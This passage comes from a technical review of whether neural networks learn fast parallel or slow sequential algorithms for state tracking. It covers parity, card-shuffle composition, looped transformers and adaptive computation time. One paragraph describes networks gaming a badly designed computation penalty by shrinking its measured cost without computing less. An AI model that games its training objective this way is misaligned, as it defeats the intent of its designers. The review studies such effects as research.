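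More layers could even hurt performance. On a task that combines three separate parities, the best 10-layer network was almost perfect, while the best 16-layer network reached only 81%. The deeper network can express everything the shallower one can, because its extra layers can pass the result through unchanged. In both cases, a good solution fits in the network but training doesn't find it, as the learnability explanation predicts.

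### Signs of counting

The parity networks' errors suggest that they counted the 1s in a string rather than tracking whether the number so far was odd or even. When Liu and colleagues changed the proportion of 1s in the test strings, accuracy fell, and the networks did badly on strings with an unusual number of 1s. A network that tracked only odd or even would be unaffected by how many 1s a string contains. A network that counts has to learn the right output for each total, and it gets almost no practice with totals above 65, because a string of 100 random bits has that many 1s only about 0.1% of the time. Accuracy also dropped sharply on sequences longer than those in training. LSTMs, which are recurrent networks, kept perfect accuracy on both tests.

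The marker task has a different shortcut. If a network finds the last time the marker was at a wall, it can work out the current position from the moves since then. Liu and colleagues found attention heads that picked out these moments, which matches a two-layer solution they had constructed by hand. The task is also easy to learn gradually, because a network that looks only at recent moves is often correct. On a line of four positions, for example, three moves to the right in a row always put the marker at the right-hand wall. With shuffles, ignoring even one early update can make every later answer wrong.

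Transformers can learn the sequential solution too. Liu and colleagues had a transformer write out the state after each symbol and read it back, and they biased its attention toward recent tokens. The network then stayed accurate on longer sequences and on unusual proportions of 1s, as the LSTM did. The written states and the attention bias both change the task to favour sequential solutions, so this result isn't evidence that training prefers them.

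The training labels also affect what transformers learn. For parity, the label after each symbol is the parity of all the bits so far, so the network gets partial results to learn from, starting with the first bit alone. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues hid a random share of the labels while training on shuffles of five objects. As labels became rarer, transformers often failed to find a good solution, while LSTMs remained accurate. Hiding labels doesn't change which solutions fit in the network or how long they take to run, so neither limited depth nor a preference for speed can explain this failure.

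### Two algorithms for shuffling cards

Finding out which shortcut a network uses requires looking inside it. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) did this in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* for networks that track the order of three or five objects through 100 shuffles. They mostly used Pythia and GPT-2 language models, which they trained to give the order after every shuffle.

Suppose three cards start in the order ABC and we apply the swaps *a*, *b*, *a*, *b*, where *a* swaps the first two cards and *b* swaps the last two. Applying the swaps one at a time takes four steps, giving BAC, BCA, CBA and finally CAB. A parallel scan combines the swaps before applying them to any cards. Doing *a* and then *b* always moves the first card to the end, so in round one both pairs of swaps become "move the first card to the end". Round two combines these into "move the first two cards to the end", which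 turns ABC into CAB. Each round doubles the number of updates covered, so 100 updates take seven rounds.

The other algorithm begins with a parity heuristic. Each swap turns an even arrangement into an odd one or the reverse, so four swaps of an even arrangement produce another even one. This narrows the answer from six possible orders to three, ABC, BCA and CAB. A network can compute parity in a few layers by counting the odd permutations among the updates. It then uses a scan to choose among the remaining orders.

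Li and colleagues distinguished these algorithms partly with probes, which are simple classifiers that predict the current order from a layer's activations. The longest sequence on which a probe succeeds should grow by one update with each layer if the network applies one update per layer, and double with each layer if it uses a scan. If the network starts with parity, a probe should also be able to predict the parity of the final arrangement from early layers. To check which activations the network relied on, they replaced some with activations from a run on a slightly different sequence and observed how the answer changed.

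Li and colleagues found that the trained networks consistently matched either the plain scan or the scan that starts with parity, with no sign of step-by-step simulation. They caution that a network can match the pattern expected from an algorithm without using exactly that algorithm.

The absence of step-by-step simulation is again only weak evidence about whether networks prefer fast algorithms. The main Pythia model has 12 layers, so it could apply only about the first dozen updates one at a time. But a scan that handles 100 updates also handles the first 12, so a network that has learned a scan gains nothing from a separate routine for short sequences.

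### A faster algorithm that the networks did not use

For three cards, however, one algorithm is faster than the scan and fits easily. Every shuffle of three cards is a rotation, sometimes with a swap of the first two cards before it. For example, *b* is the same as swapping the first two cards and then moving the first card to the end. A swap reverses the direction of every rotation after it. A network can therefore count the swaps before each rotation, add up the rotations as forward or backward steps, and keep the remainder after dividing by 3. It then swaps the first two cards if the number of swaps was odd.

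In the example, the two rotations come after two and four swaps. Both numbers are even, so the rotations add up to two forward steps, which turn ABC into CAB. This method takes two rounds of counting for any number of updates, while the scan takes seven rounds for 100 updates. Li and colleagues looked for the pattern that such a constant-depth algorithm would produce and did not find it. Some of their networks learned the first half of the algorithm, counting the odd permutations, but then finished with the slower scan.

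The networks had room for both algorithms but did not learn the faster one, which counts against a strong preference for low serial depth. A weaker preference caused by competition for layers is still possible, because the networks had no other task that needed the layers.

Learnability plausibly explains both algorithms. The labels after 2, 4 and 8 updates are like the mixture of easy and hard questions that let Wang and colleagues' networks learn a similar doubling algorithm. Parity also helps before the network has learned anything else, because knowing the parity raises the chance of guessing the order of three cards from one in six to one in three. The networks that used parity first learned to get it right over the whole sequence, and only then learned the order itself.

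Both algorithms need a scan and take a similar number of rounds, so speed can't determine which one a network learns. Li and colleagues found that architecture and starting weights had the most effect, and model size had little. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the algorithms, whether or not they had already trained on text. Pythia models tended to learn the plain scan if they had already trained on text, and the version with parity if they started from random weights. Some networks learned different algorithms when only the order of their training data differed.

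Li and colleagues could also influence which algorithm a network learned. Networks that first learned to predict parity went on to use parity, even Pythia models that would otherwise have learned the plain scan. Networks that first learned to predict the next symbol in sequences where certain shuffles tended to occur together always learned the plain scan. A fixed preference for simplicity would not depend on the order of the data, so it can't explain these differences on its own either.

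Networks that used the plain scan usually handled longer sequences better, and they tended to train faster and reach a lower loss. Training still often produced the version with parity, so it did not reliably find even the better of two similar algorithms.

### How much data a fast solution needs

Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, measured how many examples a six-layer transformer and a one-layer LSTM need to learn state tracking. The task was to add up a sequence of numbers modulo a fixed number. In over 200,000 training runs, they searched for the smallest sufficient training set. They counted a size as sufficient if at least one of 15 runs, with different learning rates and random seeds, reached a very low error on new examples.

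The training data came in three formats. In the first, the network was trained to output only the final answer. In the second, it output the running total at each number. In the third, it processed the whole sequence before outputting the running totals one after another. The table gives some of the results for sequences of mixed lengths.

| Task | Format | Examples for the transformer | Examples for the LSTM |
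|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, up to 10 bits | Answer only | 549 | 21 |
| Parity, up to 30 bits | Answer only | Not learned | 54 |
| Sum modulo 5, up to 20 numbers | Running total at each number | About 2 million | 80 |
| Sum modulo 5, up to 20 numbers | Totals written out afterwards | About 1,700 | About 68,000 |

Writing out the running totals for 20 numbers takes the transformer 20 passes through six layers, or 120 layers in sequence, while giving the total at each number takes a single six-layer pass. Yet the transformer learned the slower method from roughly 1,200 times fewer examples. As with the running parity, each written total depends only on the previous total and one new number, while in a single pass the network has to add up all the numbers so far. The number of labels doesn't explain the difference, since both formats provide a label for every running total.

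Limited depth can't explain this gap, because the transformer learned the single-pass method from 2 million examples. The gap is further evidence that a short runtime doesn't make an algorithm easy to learn. But here too, the experiment didn't test whether the network would learn a fast or a slow solution to the same task. The result also fits a bias toward simple functions, because adding one number to a total is a simpler function than adding up 20.

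The single-pass method needs so many examples largely because the training sequences vary in length. When every sequence had exactly 20 numbers, the transformer needed about 9,200 examples instead of 2 million. Ebrahimi and colleagues argue that transformers learn a largely separate solution for each length. For sums modulo 5 of 2 to 10 numbers with the totals written out, one transformer that learned all the lengths needed about 3.6 times as many examples as nine transformers combined, each trained on one length. LSTMs shared what they learned across lengths, except when they had to write out the totals.

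When trained on the answer alone, the LSTM learned parity from 54 examples, while the six-layer transformer never learned it. This is another case in which the slower algorithm is easier to learn, since the LSTM takes 30 sequential steps to read 30 bits. But the LSTM can't read the bits in parallel, so its success doesn't show which algorithm a network would choose if it could use either. The LSTM needed far more data when it had to write the totals out afterwards, probably because it couldn't look back at the numbers.

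### Solutions that fit but that training misses

Transformers trained only on the answer can fail on much smaller problems. Altabaa and colleagues trained four-layer transformers on 65,536 examples of 8-bit parity, but across five runs, accuracy on the training data was only 50% to 59%. There are only 256 different 8-bit strings, so a table of 256 answers would have been enough to fit the data.

Training lasted only 2,048 steps. Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed up to 250,000 steps, and their six-layer transformer learned 10-bit parity from 364 examples with only the answer as a label. So transformers can learn short parities from the answer alone, but slowly. Liu and colleagues' two-layer networks learned parity over 100 bits, probably largely because they were given a label after every bit.

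Altabaa and colleagues also tested chains of lookups. In the string *cdacba*, the last symbol is *a*. The previous *a* is followed by *c*, so one hop gives *c*. The *c* before that one is followed by *d*, so two hops give *d*. In principle, four layers are enough for three hops. In the first layer, every position records the symbol before it. In the second, each position uses these records to find where one hop leads. The third and fourth layers each add one more hop.

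The transformers learned one hop at every length up to 256 symbols. They learned two hops only for strings of 8 symbols, and did not learn three hops at any length. These failures could reflect the small number of training steps or a bias toward simpler functions. Limited depth can't explain them if the four-layer construction works, and a preference for fast algorithms can't either, because the missing solutions are shallow.

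The labels can matter a lot in a task with a single lookup. Altabaa and colleagues gave a network a list of a graph's edges and trained it to say whether a particular edge was in the list. The network failed when they supplied only the final answer, but learned the task at all but one of the tested sizes when they also labelled every edge as a match or not. They moved the question to the start of the list at the same time, so the labels may not account for all of the improvement. The number of layers stayed the same, so limited depth did not cause the earlier failure.

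For larger networks, it is harder to tell whether limited depth or learnability explains a failure. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) reports experiments in which networks with 275 million parameters had to track the values of variables through 8 to 256 updates. When the updates could swap two variables, transformers did not fully learn the task even at the lengths they trained on, but Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent architecture, did.

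Liu and colleagues proved that no transformer of fixed depth and reasonable width can track arbitrary shuffles of five objects at every length, unless a widely believed conjecture about circuits is false. But a scan needs only eight rounds for 256 updates, so the proof doesn't establish why these transformers failed. Presenting the training examples in order of increasing sensitivity barely helped, which suggests that some easy-to-hard orderings don't supply the partial results a network needs. Four much larger frontier models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, did no better than chance on the two hardest kinds of task when the inputs reached 10,000 to 64,000 tokens.

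Recurrent networks can miss solutions too. In *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking*, Shakerinava, Khavari and colleagues (2026) studied diagonal state-space models, which are recurrent networks whose memory is a list of numbers. At each step, the network multiplies each number by one value and adds another, independently of the other numbers in the list. They proved that one such layer can track a set of reversible updates only if the order of the updates never matters, as in addition. Two layers can track shuffles of three cards, using the fast algorithm that counts swaps and rotations. The first layer tracks whether the number of swaps is odd or even, and the second rotates forwards or backwards depending on the result.

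Training did not find this solution. Shakerinava and colleagues trained several kinds of two-layer diagonal model on sequences of up to 60 shuffles, starting with short ones, and none reached 90% accuracy on sequences of 100 or more. An ordinary recurrent network stayed above 90% on sequences of up to 1,000. The test measured only accuracy on longer sequences, so the diagonal models may have fitted the shorter ones in some other way.

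When Shakerinava and colleagues started training close enough to the solution they had built by hand, the model learned the task and handled sequences at least four times as long as those in training. The architecture and the available solutions were the same, so neither expressivity nor runtime can explain why training had failed from ordinary starting weights. A small solution volume could explain the failure, because random starting weights would rarely be close enough to the solution for gradient descent to reach it.

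## Experiments that vary the time allowed, the architecture and the starting point

Most of the transformers that learned to track shuffles had too few layers to apply one update at a time. A looped transformer applies the same block of layers repeatedly, so researchers can increase its serial depth without adding weights. With 32 loops, it has enough depth to process 32 updates either one at a time or with a parallel scan.

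In *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) varied the number of loops and measured how fast the learned algorithms ran. Their networks received a sequence of updates and, at each position, had to give the combined effect of the updates so far. The updates were shuffles of four objects (S4, which has 24 shuffles), shuffles of five objects (S5, with 120), or only the even shuffles of five objects (A5, with 60). Other networks computed parity or added numbers modulo 60. Most of the networks used a two-layer block and trained on sequences of up to 32 updates.

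### When each answer settles

Zhang and colleagues read off the network's answer at every position after every loop. A position's settling time is the first loop after which its answer no longer changes. If the network uses a shortcut of fixed depth, such as counting, the last position's settling time is the same for 32 updates as for 16. If it uses a parallel scan, the settling time increases by a fixed number of loops each time the number of updates doubles. If it uses a sequential algorithm, the settling time doubles when the number of updates doubles.

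They calibrated this measure on a parity network that received its nth bit only at loop n, so it had to work sequentially. The settling time grew by exactly one loop per bit, as expected. An answer might become readable some time after the network has computed it, so they also replaced the network's internal state at one position partway through a run. The replacement spoiled only later positions that the network had not yet finished.

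The simpler test of removing a loop to see whether the answer changes can't identify the algorithm. Once a network has settled, further loops do nothing, so removing one doesn't change the answer, whatever the network did earlier. In all 50 networks where Zhang and colleagues could test this, skipping a single loop left every solved example correct.

On S4 and A5, every network that learned the task worked sequentially. Each loop extended the run of correct answers by about the same number of positions, whatever the length of the sequence. At two positions per loop, for example, the answer at position 20 becomes correct at around loop 10.

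### As slow as the deadline allows

A network that has *T* loops for *n* updates must solve at least *n*/*T* positions per loop to finish in time. The measured speeds were close to this minimum.

| Loops allowed for *n* updates | Slowest speed that finishes in time | Speed on S4 | Speed on A5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2*n* | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| *n* | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| *n*/2 | 2 | 2.00 | 1.90 |
| *n*/4 | 4 | 4.00 | About 2.5 |

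Across 23 networks and an eightfold range of budgets, speed was proportional to *n*/*T* raised to the power 0.98 ± 0.04. Halving the number of loops, *T*, therefore almost doubled the speed.

If training favoured low serial depth among the algorithms that fit in a network's weights, speed would stay high under loose budgets and the exponent would be near 0. Small networks reached four positions per loop on S4 when the budget required it, so a solution that fast fits in their weights. At that speed, 32 updates take 8 loops, but networks given 64 loops used almost all of them.

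In some runs with tight budgets, the number of loops grew only with the logarithm of the length, reaching about 8 for 32 updates. A parallel scan covers 32 updates in five rounds, and *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that transformers whose depth grows logarithmically can solve such problems. S4 also has a shortcut of fixed depth. Yet the networks worked sequentially, at about two positions per loop, and ran out of loops before finishing. Small networks got 69% of the positions right on 32 shuffles after 8 loops, and 97% when Zhang and colleagues let them run for 16.

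Training had missed a solution that was both faster and more accurate. Difficulty in finding the scan explains this. Limited depth and a preference for speed do not, at least if the general proof carries over to blocks this small. Giving the networks the information about position that a scan needs to pair up neighbours did not change the algorithm, which suggests that they had not missed the scan for lack of that information.

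### A deadline is not a price

The loop limit acts as a deadline. All the loops run no matter when the answers settle, so a network that finishes at loop 8 of 64 gets the same loss as one that finishes at loop 63 if both are right. Some networks that learn when to stop are instead trained with a penalty added to the loss for every loop used.

Being slow therefore did not reduce the networks' reward. These results are evidence against the possibility, raised by Carlsmith, that gradient descent favours speed independently of reward. They provide little evidence about what happens when saving computation improves the reward, because the networks had no other task to use the spare loops for.

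Zhang and colleagues attribute the close match between speed and deadline to simplicity bias, since a loop that covers more updates has to compute a more complicated function. On S4, there are 24 × 24 = 576 ways to combine the result so far with one new shuffle, and 13,824 with two. But the match could also arise without any preference for fast or slow algorithms. A network that is too slow gets the last positions wrong, so the gradient pushes it to speed up. That push stops once the network finishes on time and the loss is near zero, so networks that start out slow will end up at the deadline.

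Starting from a fast network separates these two accounts. Zhang and colleagues took S4 networks trained under the logarithmic budget, where they solved 2.4 positions per loop, and continued training them with one loop per update. All four runs learned to meet the new budget, and their speed fell to 1.2 positions per loop. If the networks preferred speed, they should have stayed fast, since a looser deadline still allows a fast solution. A gradient that merely stops at the deadline would also have left them fast.

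However, the fast solution did slightly worse under the new budget. Networks trained with few loops often get worse when they keep looping after they have finished. On 32 shuffles, the accuracy of such networks fell from 97% after 16 loops to 85% after 32. Slowing down may therefore have been the easiest way for continued training to reduce these errors. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that they have not shown that a faster solution exists that is equally easy to train under the same budget.

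Fast and slow solutions also perform differently on sequences longer than those used in training. With 64 shuffles (twice the training length) and ample loops, networks that had learned to cover one position per loop typically solved 98% of the sequence. Those that covered two positions per loop solved 19%, and those that covered four solved none of it. A bias toward rules that work at any length would favor some of these solutions over others even if runtime had no influence.

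### Networks that run ahead of the deadline

However many loops they were allowed, parity networks covered at least 1 to 1.5 bits per loop and did nothing in any loops left over. Zhang and colleagues explain that attention can handle more than one bit as easily as one, so a slower rule would be no simpler. This looks more like a minimum useful step than a preference for speed, because a strong preference would have led to counting.

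A single network can also run at several speeds. In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) trained looped transformers to follow eight links from a starting node in a graph, with labels only for the final answer. In a network with eight loops, some walks advanced mostly one node per loop, while others advanced mostly two, which is twice the speed required. With six loops, the speed was irregular. Zhang and colleagues labelled every position, which may be why their networks kept a steady pace.

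Wu and colleagues also showed that one set of weights could advance either one or two nodes in a loop. They froze a trained network and learned linear adjustments to its internal state just before one additional loop. One adjustment made the loop advance one node in 99.6% of cases, and another made it advance two nodes in 98.2%. So the network contained a faster step that it didn't always use. But that step was not a dependable faster algorithm, because accuracy fell to 23.6% when they applied the two-node adjustment three times in a row.

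In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) studied a similar task, in which 16 nodes form a single ring and the network has to report which node is a given number of links ahead, up to 15. With 16 loops, most of the networks they examined advanced about one link per loop. On eight-link questions, they finished by loop 12 and did nothing useful afterwards. But the same weights also had to answer 15-link questions within 16 loops, so one link per loop is close to the slowest speed that works. Networks with four loops covered several links per loop.

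The networks with 16 loops did not use a faster route around the ring. Twelve links forward lead to the same node as four links backward, yet the network that Sesodia and colleagues checked still followed all twelve links forward, one at a time. Going backward would have taken a third as many steps, but the network would have had to learn a second rule and when to use it.

### Learning the step before the chain

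The experiments by Zhang and colleagues also show that the order in which a network learns the parts of an algorithm matters a lot. To combine two shuffles, a network has to learn a table of all possible pairs, which has 576 entries for S4, 3,600 for A5 and 14,400 for S5. With sequences of only two shuffles, the smallest network learned the S4 table in about 500 training steps and the A5 table in about 4,000. It had not learned the S5 table after 40,000 steps, but a wider network learned it in 6,500.

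The usual curriculum starts with sequences of up to four shuffles, so the network has to learn the table and how to chain its entries at the same time. This never worked on S5. Zhang and colleagues then trained the wider network on pairs alone for 20,000 steps before introducing longer sequences. All ten runs succeeded, and the trained networks got at least 92% of sequences entirely right at twice the training length.

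The successful networks ran at one position per loop. The curriculum changed neither the runtime of this solution nor the network's capacity to express it, so only learnability can explain why networks found it under one curriculum and not the other. The order of training may not account for the whole difference, because the table-first runs also trained for longer, 62,000 steps in total against at most 48,000 for the four standard stages.

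The size of the table predicts the difficulty of training better than the complexity class does. The conditional limit that Liu and colleagues proved for tracking shuffles of five objects does not by itself explain the failure, because A5 belongs to the same complexity class and networks learned it from scratch, without the table-first stage, in 8 of 22 runs. The other 14 never got past the second position.

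Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, saw a similar pattern in looped transformers that chain facts stored in their weights, for example to name the spouse of a song's performer. They added longer chains only after the network had mastered shorter ones. One network took over 1.3 million training steps to find a rule that handled chains of four facts, then about 8,000 or fewer to extend it to each further fact, up to 19. Deeper networks, which ran more loops, could learn longer chains, up to 16 facts with seven loops.

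### Starting from a working solution

A network that has already learned a sequential algorithm can adapt it to a new deadline much more reliably than another network can learn it from scratch. Zhang and colleagues used a warm start, in which training begins from weights that already solve a related problem. They took A5 networks that had learned with one loop per update and retrained them under the logarithmic budget. All four attempts succeeded, and the speed doubled from 1.0 to 2.0. If each attempt had the same 8-in-22 chance as a run from scratch, the probability of all four succeeding would be only about 2%, and runs from scratch did even worse under the logarithmic budget.

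The architecture, task and deadline were the same with and without the warm start, so the solution's runtime did not keep other runs from learning it. The result comes from only four runs, but it agrees with the finding that hand-built starting weights let diagonal state-space models track three cards.

A sequential solution can also be hard to learn when the network is forced to work sequentially. Zhang and colleagues forced this by revealing each update only at the loop with the same number. Networks still learned parity, and worked at four times the training length, but they failed on A5 and S5. Labelling the revealed positions after every loop did not help. Networks that see the whole sequence from the start reach each position at about the loop when this schedule would reveal it, so the schedule seems to allow much the same algorithm. Zhang and colleagues don't establish why it fails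 on A5 and S5, but the failure shows that intermediate supervision isn't always enough to make a sequential algorithm learnable.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, worked out exactly how the starting weights can block learning in a simplified looped transformer whose task is to tell which nodes of a graph are connected. The weights matter only through a single ratio, γ. After *K* loops, the part of the network's state that depends on the graph has been multiplied by γ^((3^*K* − 1)/2), and if this factor is tiny, the gradient is tiny too.

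With a starting value of γ = 0.96, the factor is 0.2 for four loops, about 4 × 10⁻⁷ for six and about 10⁻⁵⁸ for eight. In experiments from this starting point, networks with up to four loops reached the best solution, while those with six or eight stayed near their initial loss, even with separately tuned learning rates. With a starting value of γ = 0.999, the factor for eight loops is 0.04, and networks with four, six and eight loops all solved every test graph. Yang and colleagues caution that networks starting from this value already do better before any training, so faster learning doesn't fully explain the improvement. Still, the same deep solution was available from both starting points, and gradient descent could reach it only from γ = 0.999.

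### Does weight sharing make a network sequential?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that weight tying, the reuse of one block of weights in every loop, changes which algorithm a transformer learns. They argue that ordinary transformers learn parallel scans on these tasks, while looped ones learn to work sequentially. Their experiments support the claim about looped transformers well, at least for small networks.

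The first half relies largely on the earlier work by Liu and colleagues and Li and colleagues. Their networks had too few layers for a sequential algorithm, whereas many of Zhang and colleagues' networks had a loop for every update, so the comparison changes the time available as well as the weight sharing. The runs with a logarithmic budget are a fairer comparison, because those networks also had too little time to go one update at a time and still learned a sequential algorithm. But they also differ from the ordinary transformers in size, sequence length and training.

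Zhang and colleagues also varied weight sharing. They built 12-layer networks with between one and twelve separate sets of weights, then tested them on 64 updates. When every layer kept the same width, networks with twelve sets got 26% of positions right on S4 and 15% on A5, compared with 21% and 10% for networks with one set. But the networks with twelve sets also had about ten times as many parameters.

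When Zhang and colleagues narrowed the layers to keep the number of parameters equal, full untying lowered accuracy on S4 to 15%, and every A5 network with three or more sets of weights stayed at chance. Some networks with partial sharing still did better than fully tied ones, and the narrow layers may have caused part of the drop. All the accuracies are low, including those of the tied networks. Most importantly, the comparison covers accuracy and not settling times, so it doesn't show that the untied networks used a scan.

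The comparison by Sesodia and colleagues shows more clearly what tying does. They trained a block of four layers that ran eight times and an ordinary transformer with 32 separate layers, so both had the same serial depth, but the ordinary one had eight times as many parameters. At one learning rate, the looped network solved the ring task in all five runs and the ordinary one in none. At a learning rate about a third as high, the looped network again solved it in all five runs, and the ordinary one in four. The ordinary transformer could evidently express a solution, and lowering the learning rate was enough for training to find one. At the original rate, adding a loss on three intermediate layers also let the ordinary transformer solve the task in two of five runs.

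The two networks learned different solutions. In the looped network's state, Sesodia and colleagues could read the nodes along the path of a four-link question one after another, a few layers apart. In the ordinary transformer, they could read no node beyond the start for the first 25 layers, then all four between layers 26 and 30. This could be a quick computation that starts late or a slow one whose early stages simple probes can't read, so it isn't clear evidence of a scan.

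Weight tying does not always produce a sequential algorithm. Yang and colleagues' network reuses one block, and each loop triples the distance covered, as each layer did in Ye and colleagues' simplified transformer. A network trained with three loops on paths of four nodes could handle paths of 16 nodes when run for six loops. But the block's design builds in the tripling. *Transformer Working Memory Enables Regular Language Reasoning and Natural Language Length Extrapolation* (2023) also builds in a parallel tree of logarithmic depth, by combining weight sharing with attention to only a few widely spaced positions in each layer. Tying favours an algorithm that repeats one step, and the block's design affects whether each repetition adds one update or multiplies the distance covered.

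Zhang and colleagues' networks had at most about 25 million parameters, and they learned exact tasks with a label at every position. These experiments don't show whether weight tying has the same effect in large language models.

### Which algorithm suits the network

*What Can Neural Networks Reason About?* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2019) explains why the same task can favour different algorithms in different networks, using a theory called algorithmic alignment. A network aligns well with an algorithm if each of the network's parts, or modules, can carry out one step of the algorithm and every step is easy to learn. Xu, Li and colleagues measure this by multiplying the number of modules by the number of examples needed to learn the hardest step, and a lower total means better alignment. For a network with ten modules and a hardest step that takes 500 examples to learn, the total is 5,000.

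The main example is the Bellman–Ford algorithm for shortest paths. In every round, each node adds each neighbour's current distance to the length of the connecting edge and keeps the smallest sum. A graph neural network already has this structure, since it updates all the nodes of a graph at once using messages from their neighbours, so it only has to learn one short formula, while a plain feedforward network has to learn the entire loop.

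Xu and colleagues prove that good alignment reduces the number of examples needed, but only under strong assumptions. The proof assumes that the modules train one after another, each with correct labels for its own step, and that small errors don't grow too much along the way. In one example, the task is to add up the squared differences between all pairs of objects. The bound on the number of examples is larger for a plain network than for an aligned one by a factor on the order of the square of the number of objects, or about 100 for ten objects. They found the same pattern in experiments where networks trained only on final answers, a setting the theorem doesn't cover.

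Runtime matters in this theory only if it changes how many modules a network needs or how hard their steps are. An algorithm has an advantage if its steps are easy for the network, whether it is parallel or sequential. The looped transformer results fit this well. On group products, one shared block can learn a single table and reuse it, and the hardest cases are those with the largest table.

### Teaching graph networks fast and slow algorithms

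Engelmayer, Georgiev and Veličković (2023), in *Parallel Algorithms Align with Neural Execution*, compared how well networks learn parallel and sequential algorithms. They trained four kinds of graph network to imitate a particular algorithm, using labels for its intermediate steps. The training inputs had 4 to 16 items, and the test inputs had 64.

For searching a sorted list, the sequential target was binary search, which repeatedly halves the range, and the parallel target compared every item with the sought value at once. All four networks learned the parallel method perfectly, while their scores on binary search ranged from 3% to 80%. For sorting, the sequential target was bubble sort, which swaps one pair at a time, and the parallel target swapped many neighbouring pairs at once. Every network scored higher on the parallel method (52% against 35% in one case), but results varied a lot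 between runs. For finding groups of nodes that can all reach one another, the networks scored 41% to 82% on a partly parallel method and 26% to 35% on a sequential one.

Sequential algorithms are probably harder for these networks to learn because most nodes have to stay idle at each step. In every step of binary search on 64 items, one node does useful work while the other 63 have to keep their values unchanged as messages keep arriving. The network has to learn to do this as well as the search itself. In the parallel method, every node makes one comparison and is finished. However, Engelmayer and colleagues found that the share of nodes doing useful work predicted accuracy only loosely, and in very small networks one architecture did slightly better with bubble sort, which is sequential.

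Researchers chose the algorithm in these experiments, so the results can't show which one a network would learn on its own. They do show how networks could come to favor fast algorithms just because they are easier to learn. Fast parallel algorithms are often easier to learn for a network built to update everything at once.

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2023), in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision*, compared two graph networks trained to sort. One was trained with labels for every step of insertion sort. The other was given only the final order, so it did not have to follow that algorithm. The network with step labels filled in its answer gradually, partly following the sequential algorithm. The other had almost all of its final answer after the first few steps, although it had as many steps available as items to sort.

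Such networks scored about the same when they were allowed more time. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova let the number of steps grow in proportion to the number of items, to its square, or at rates in between, and the score stayed between 90% and 91%. These networks apply the same weights at every step, as looped transformers do, but they finished early instead of spreading the work over all the steps allowed.

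A preference for fast algorithms predicts the result on sorting but not the one on group products, while ease of learning can account for both. In this version of sorting, the network only has to match each item with the largest item smaller than it, which it can do by comparing that item with all the others at once. The labels do not reward partial orderings along the way. For a product of shuffles, each label can be computed from the previous result and one new shuffle, so a network can improve by extending its correct answers one position at a time.

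Removing the step labels doesn't produce a fast solution when the task has no easy parallel step. On depth-first search, which follows one path through a graph until it has to turn back, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's network without step labels scored 35%, and a standard network with them scored 40%. Both kinds scored above 99% on breadth-first search, which explores all directions at once.

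## Models that can choose how long to compute

Most of the looped transformers described so far ran every loop even if they had already finished, so a faster solution did not reduce computation. If a network can stop early, its designers can add a penalty to the loss for every step it takes. This builds a speed preference of known strength into training, which researchers can compare with ordinary training.

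### A price on every step

In *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Graves (2016) let a recurrent network take several steps on each input before answering. At every step, a halting unit outputs a number between 0 and 1, and the network stops once these numbers add up to at least 0.99. If they are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6, the network stops at the third step. Its output is then an average of the three intermediate outputs with weights 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, where 0.3 is the remainder needed to reach 1. Training adds a penalty to the ordinary loss, equal to a constant τ times the sum of the number of steps and the remainder, which is 3.3τ here. The number of steps changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, but gradient descent can reduce the remainder by raising the first two halting values, until they add up to 0.99 and the network stops at step 2.

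To see how the time penalty τ changes the best solution, we can ignore the remainder and suppose that a network could learn to guess the parity, process the string in a few large chunks, or process it in many small ones.

| Solution | Steps | Ordinary loss | Total at τ = 0.001 | Total at τ = 0.01 | Total at τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 1 | 0.69 | 0.691 | 0.70 | 1.19 |
| Large chunks | 3 | 0.05 | 0.053 | 0.08 | 1.55 |
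| Small chunks | 10 | 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.11 | 5.01 |

The small chunks have the lowest total when the time penalty is below about 0.006, the large chunks when it is between 0.006 and 0.32, and guessing when it is higher. If two solutions had exactly the same ordinary loss, any penalty above zero would favour the faster one.

Graves trained 20 networks at each of many settings of the time penalty, which discourages extra computing steps. In the parity task, a random number of an input's 64 positions were filled with 1s or −1s, and the network had to tell whether the number of 1s was odd or even. Ordinary networks with one hidden layer got almost 40% wrong, but with time penalties of 0.03 or less the average error was below 5%. The more successful networks took more steps when more positions were filled, and the number of steps generally rose faster when the penalty was lower. Graves guesses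 from the step counts that a higher penalty leads networks to handle larger chunks of the input at each step.

In another task, networks had to apply up to ten logic gates in a row. They made almost no mistakes when the penalty per step was at most 0.01. With higher penalties, they fell back to a single step and did no better than ordinary networks, which got about 20% of sequences wrong. In addition tasks, however, networks learned from fewer examples when the penalty was higher, and the most efficient took about one step per digit.

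The results with small time penalties are the most relevant to ordinary training. Networks that learned parity under these penalties found correct solutions with widely varying runtimes. If gradient descent by itself strongly favored fast solutions, these networks should have clustered at the fast end. They also started there, because Graves set the halting unit so that an untrained network stops after about two steps. However, the networks were small, and their error rates were not all equal, so some of the slower ones may have gained a little accuracy from the extra steps.

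Networks can also avoid a badly designed penalty on computation without computing less. When Graves penalized the expected number of steps, networks set the first halting value just below the threshold, kept the later values at zero for many steps, and then stopped. The last step had a tiny weight, so it added almost nothing to the penalty, but the networks made its output large enough to dominate the weighted average.

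*Comparing Fixed and Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018) reports that a network can solve parity without learning when to stop, by processing each input a fixed number of times. With too many repetitions, accuracy rose and then fell late in training, perhaps because of exploding gradients. Long computations can therefore be hard to learn even when training doesn't penalize them.

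### A prior that works as a price

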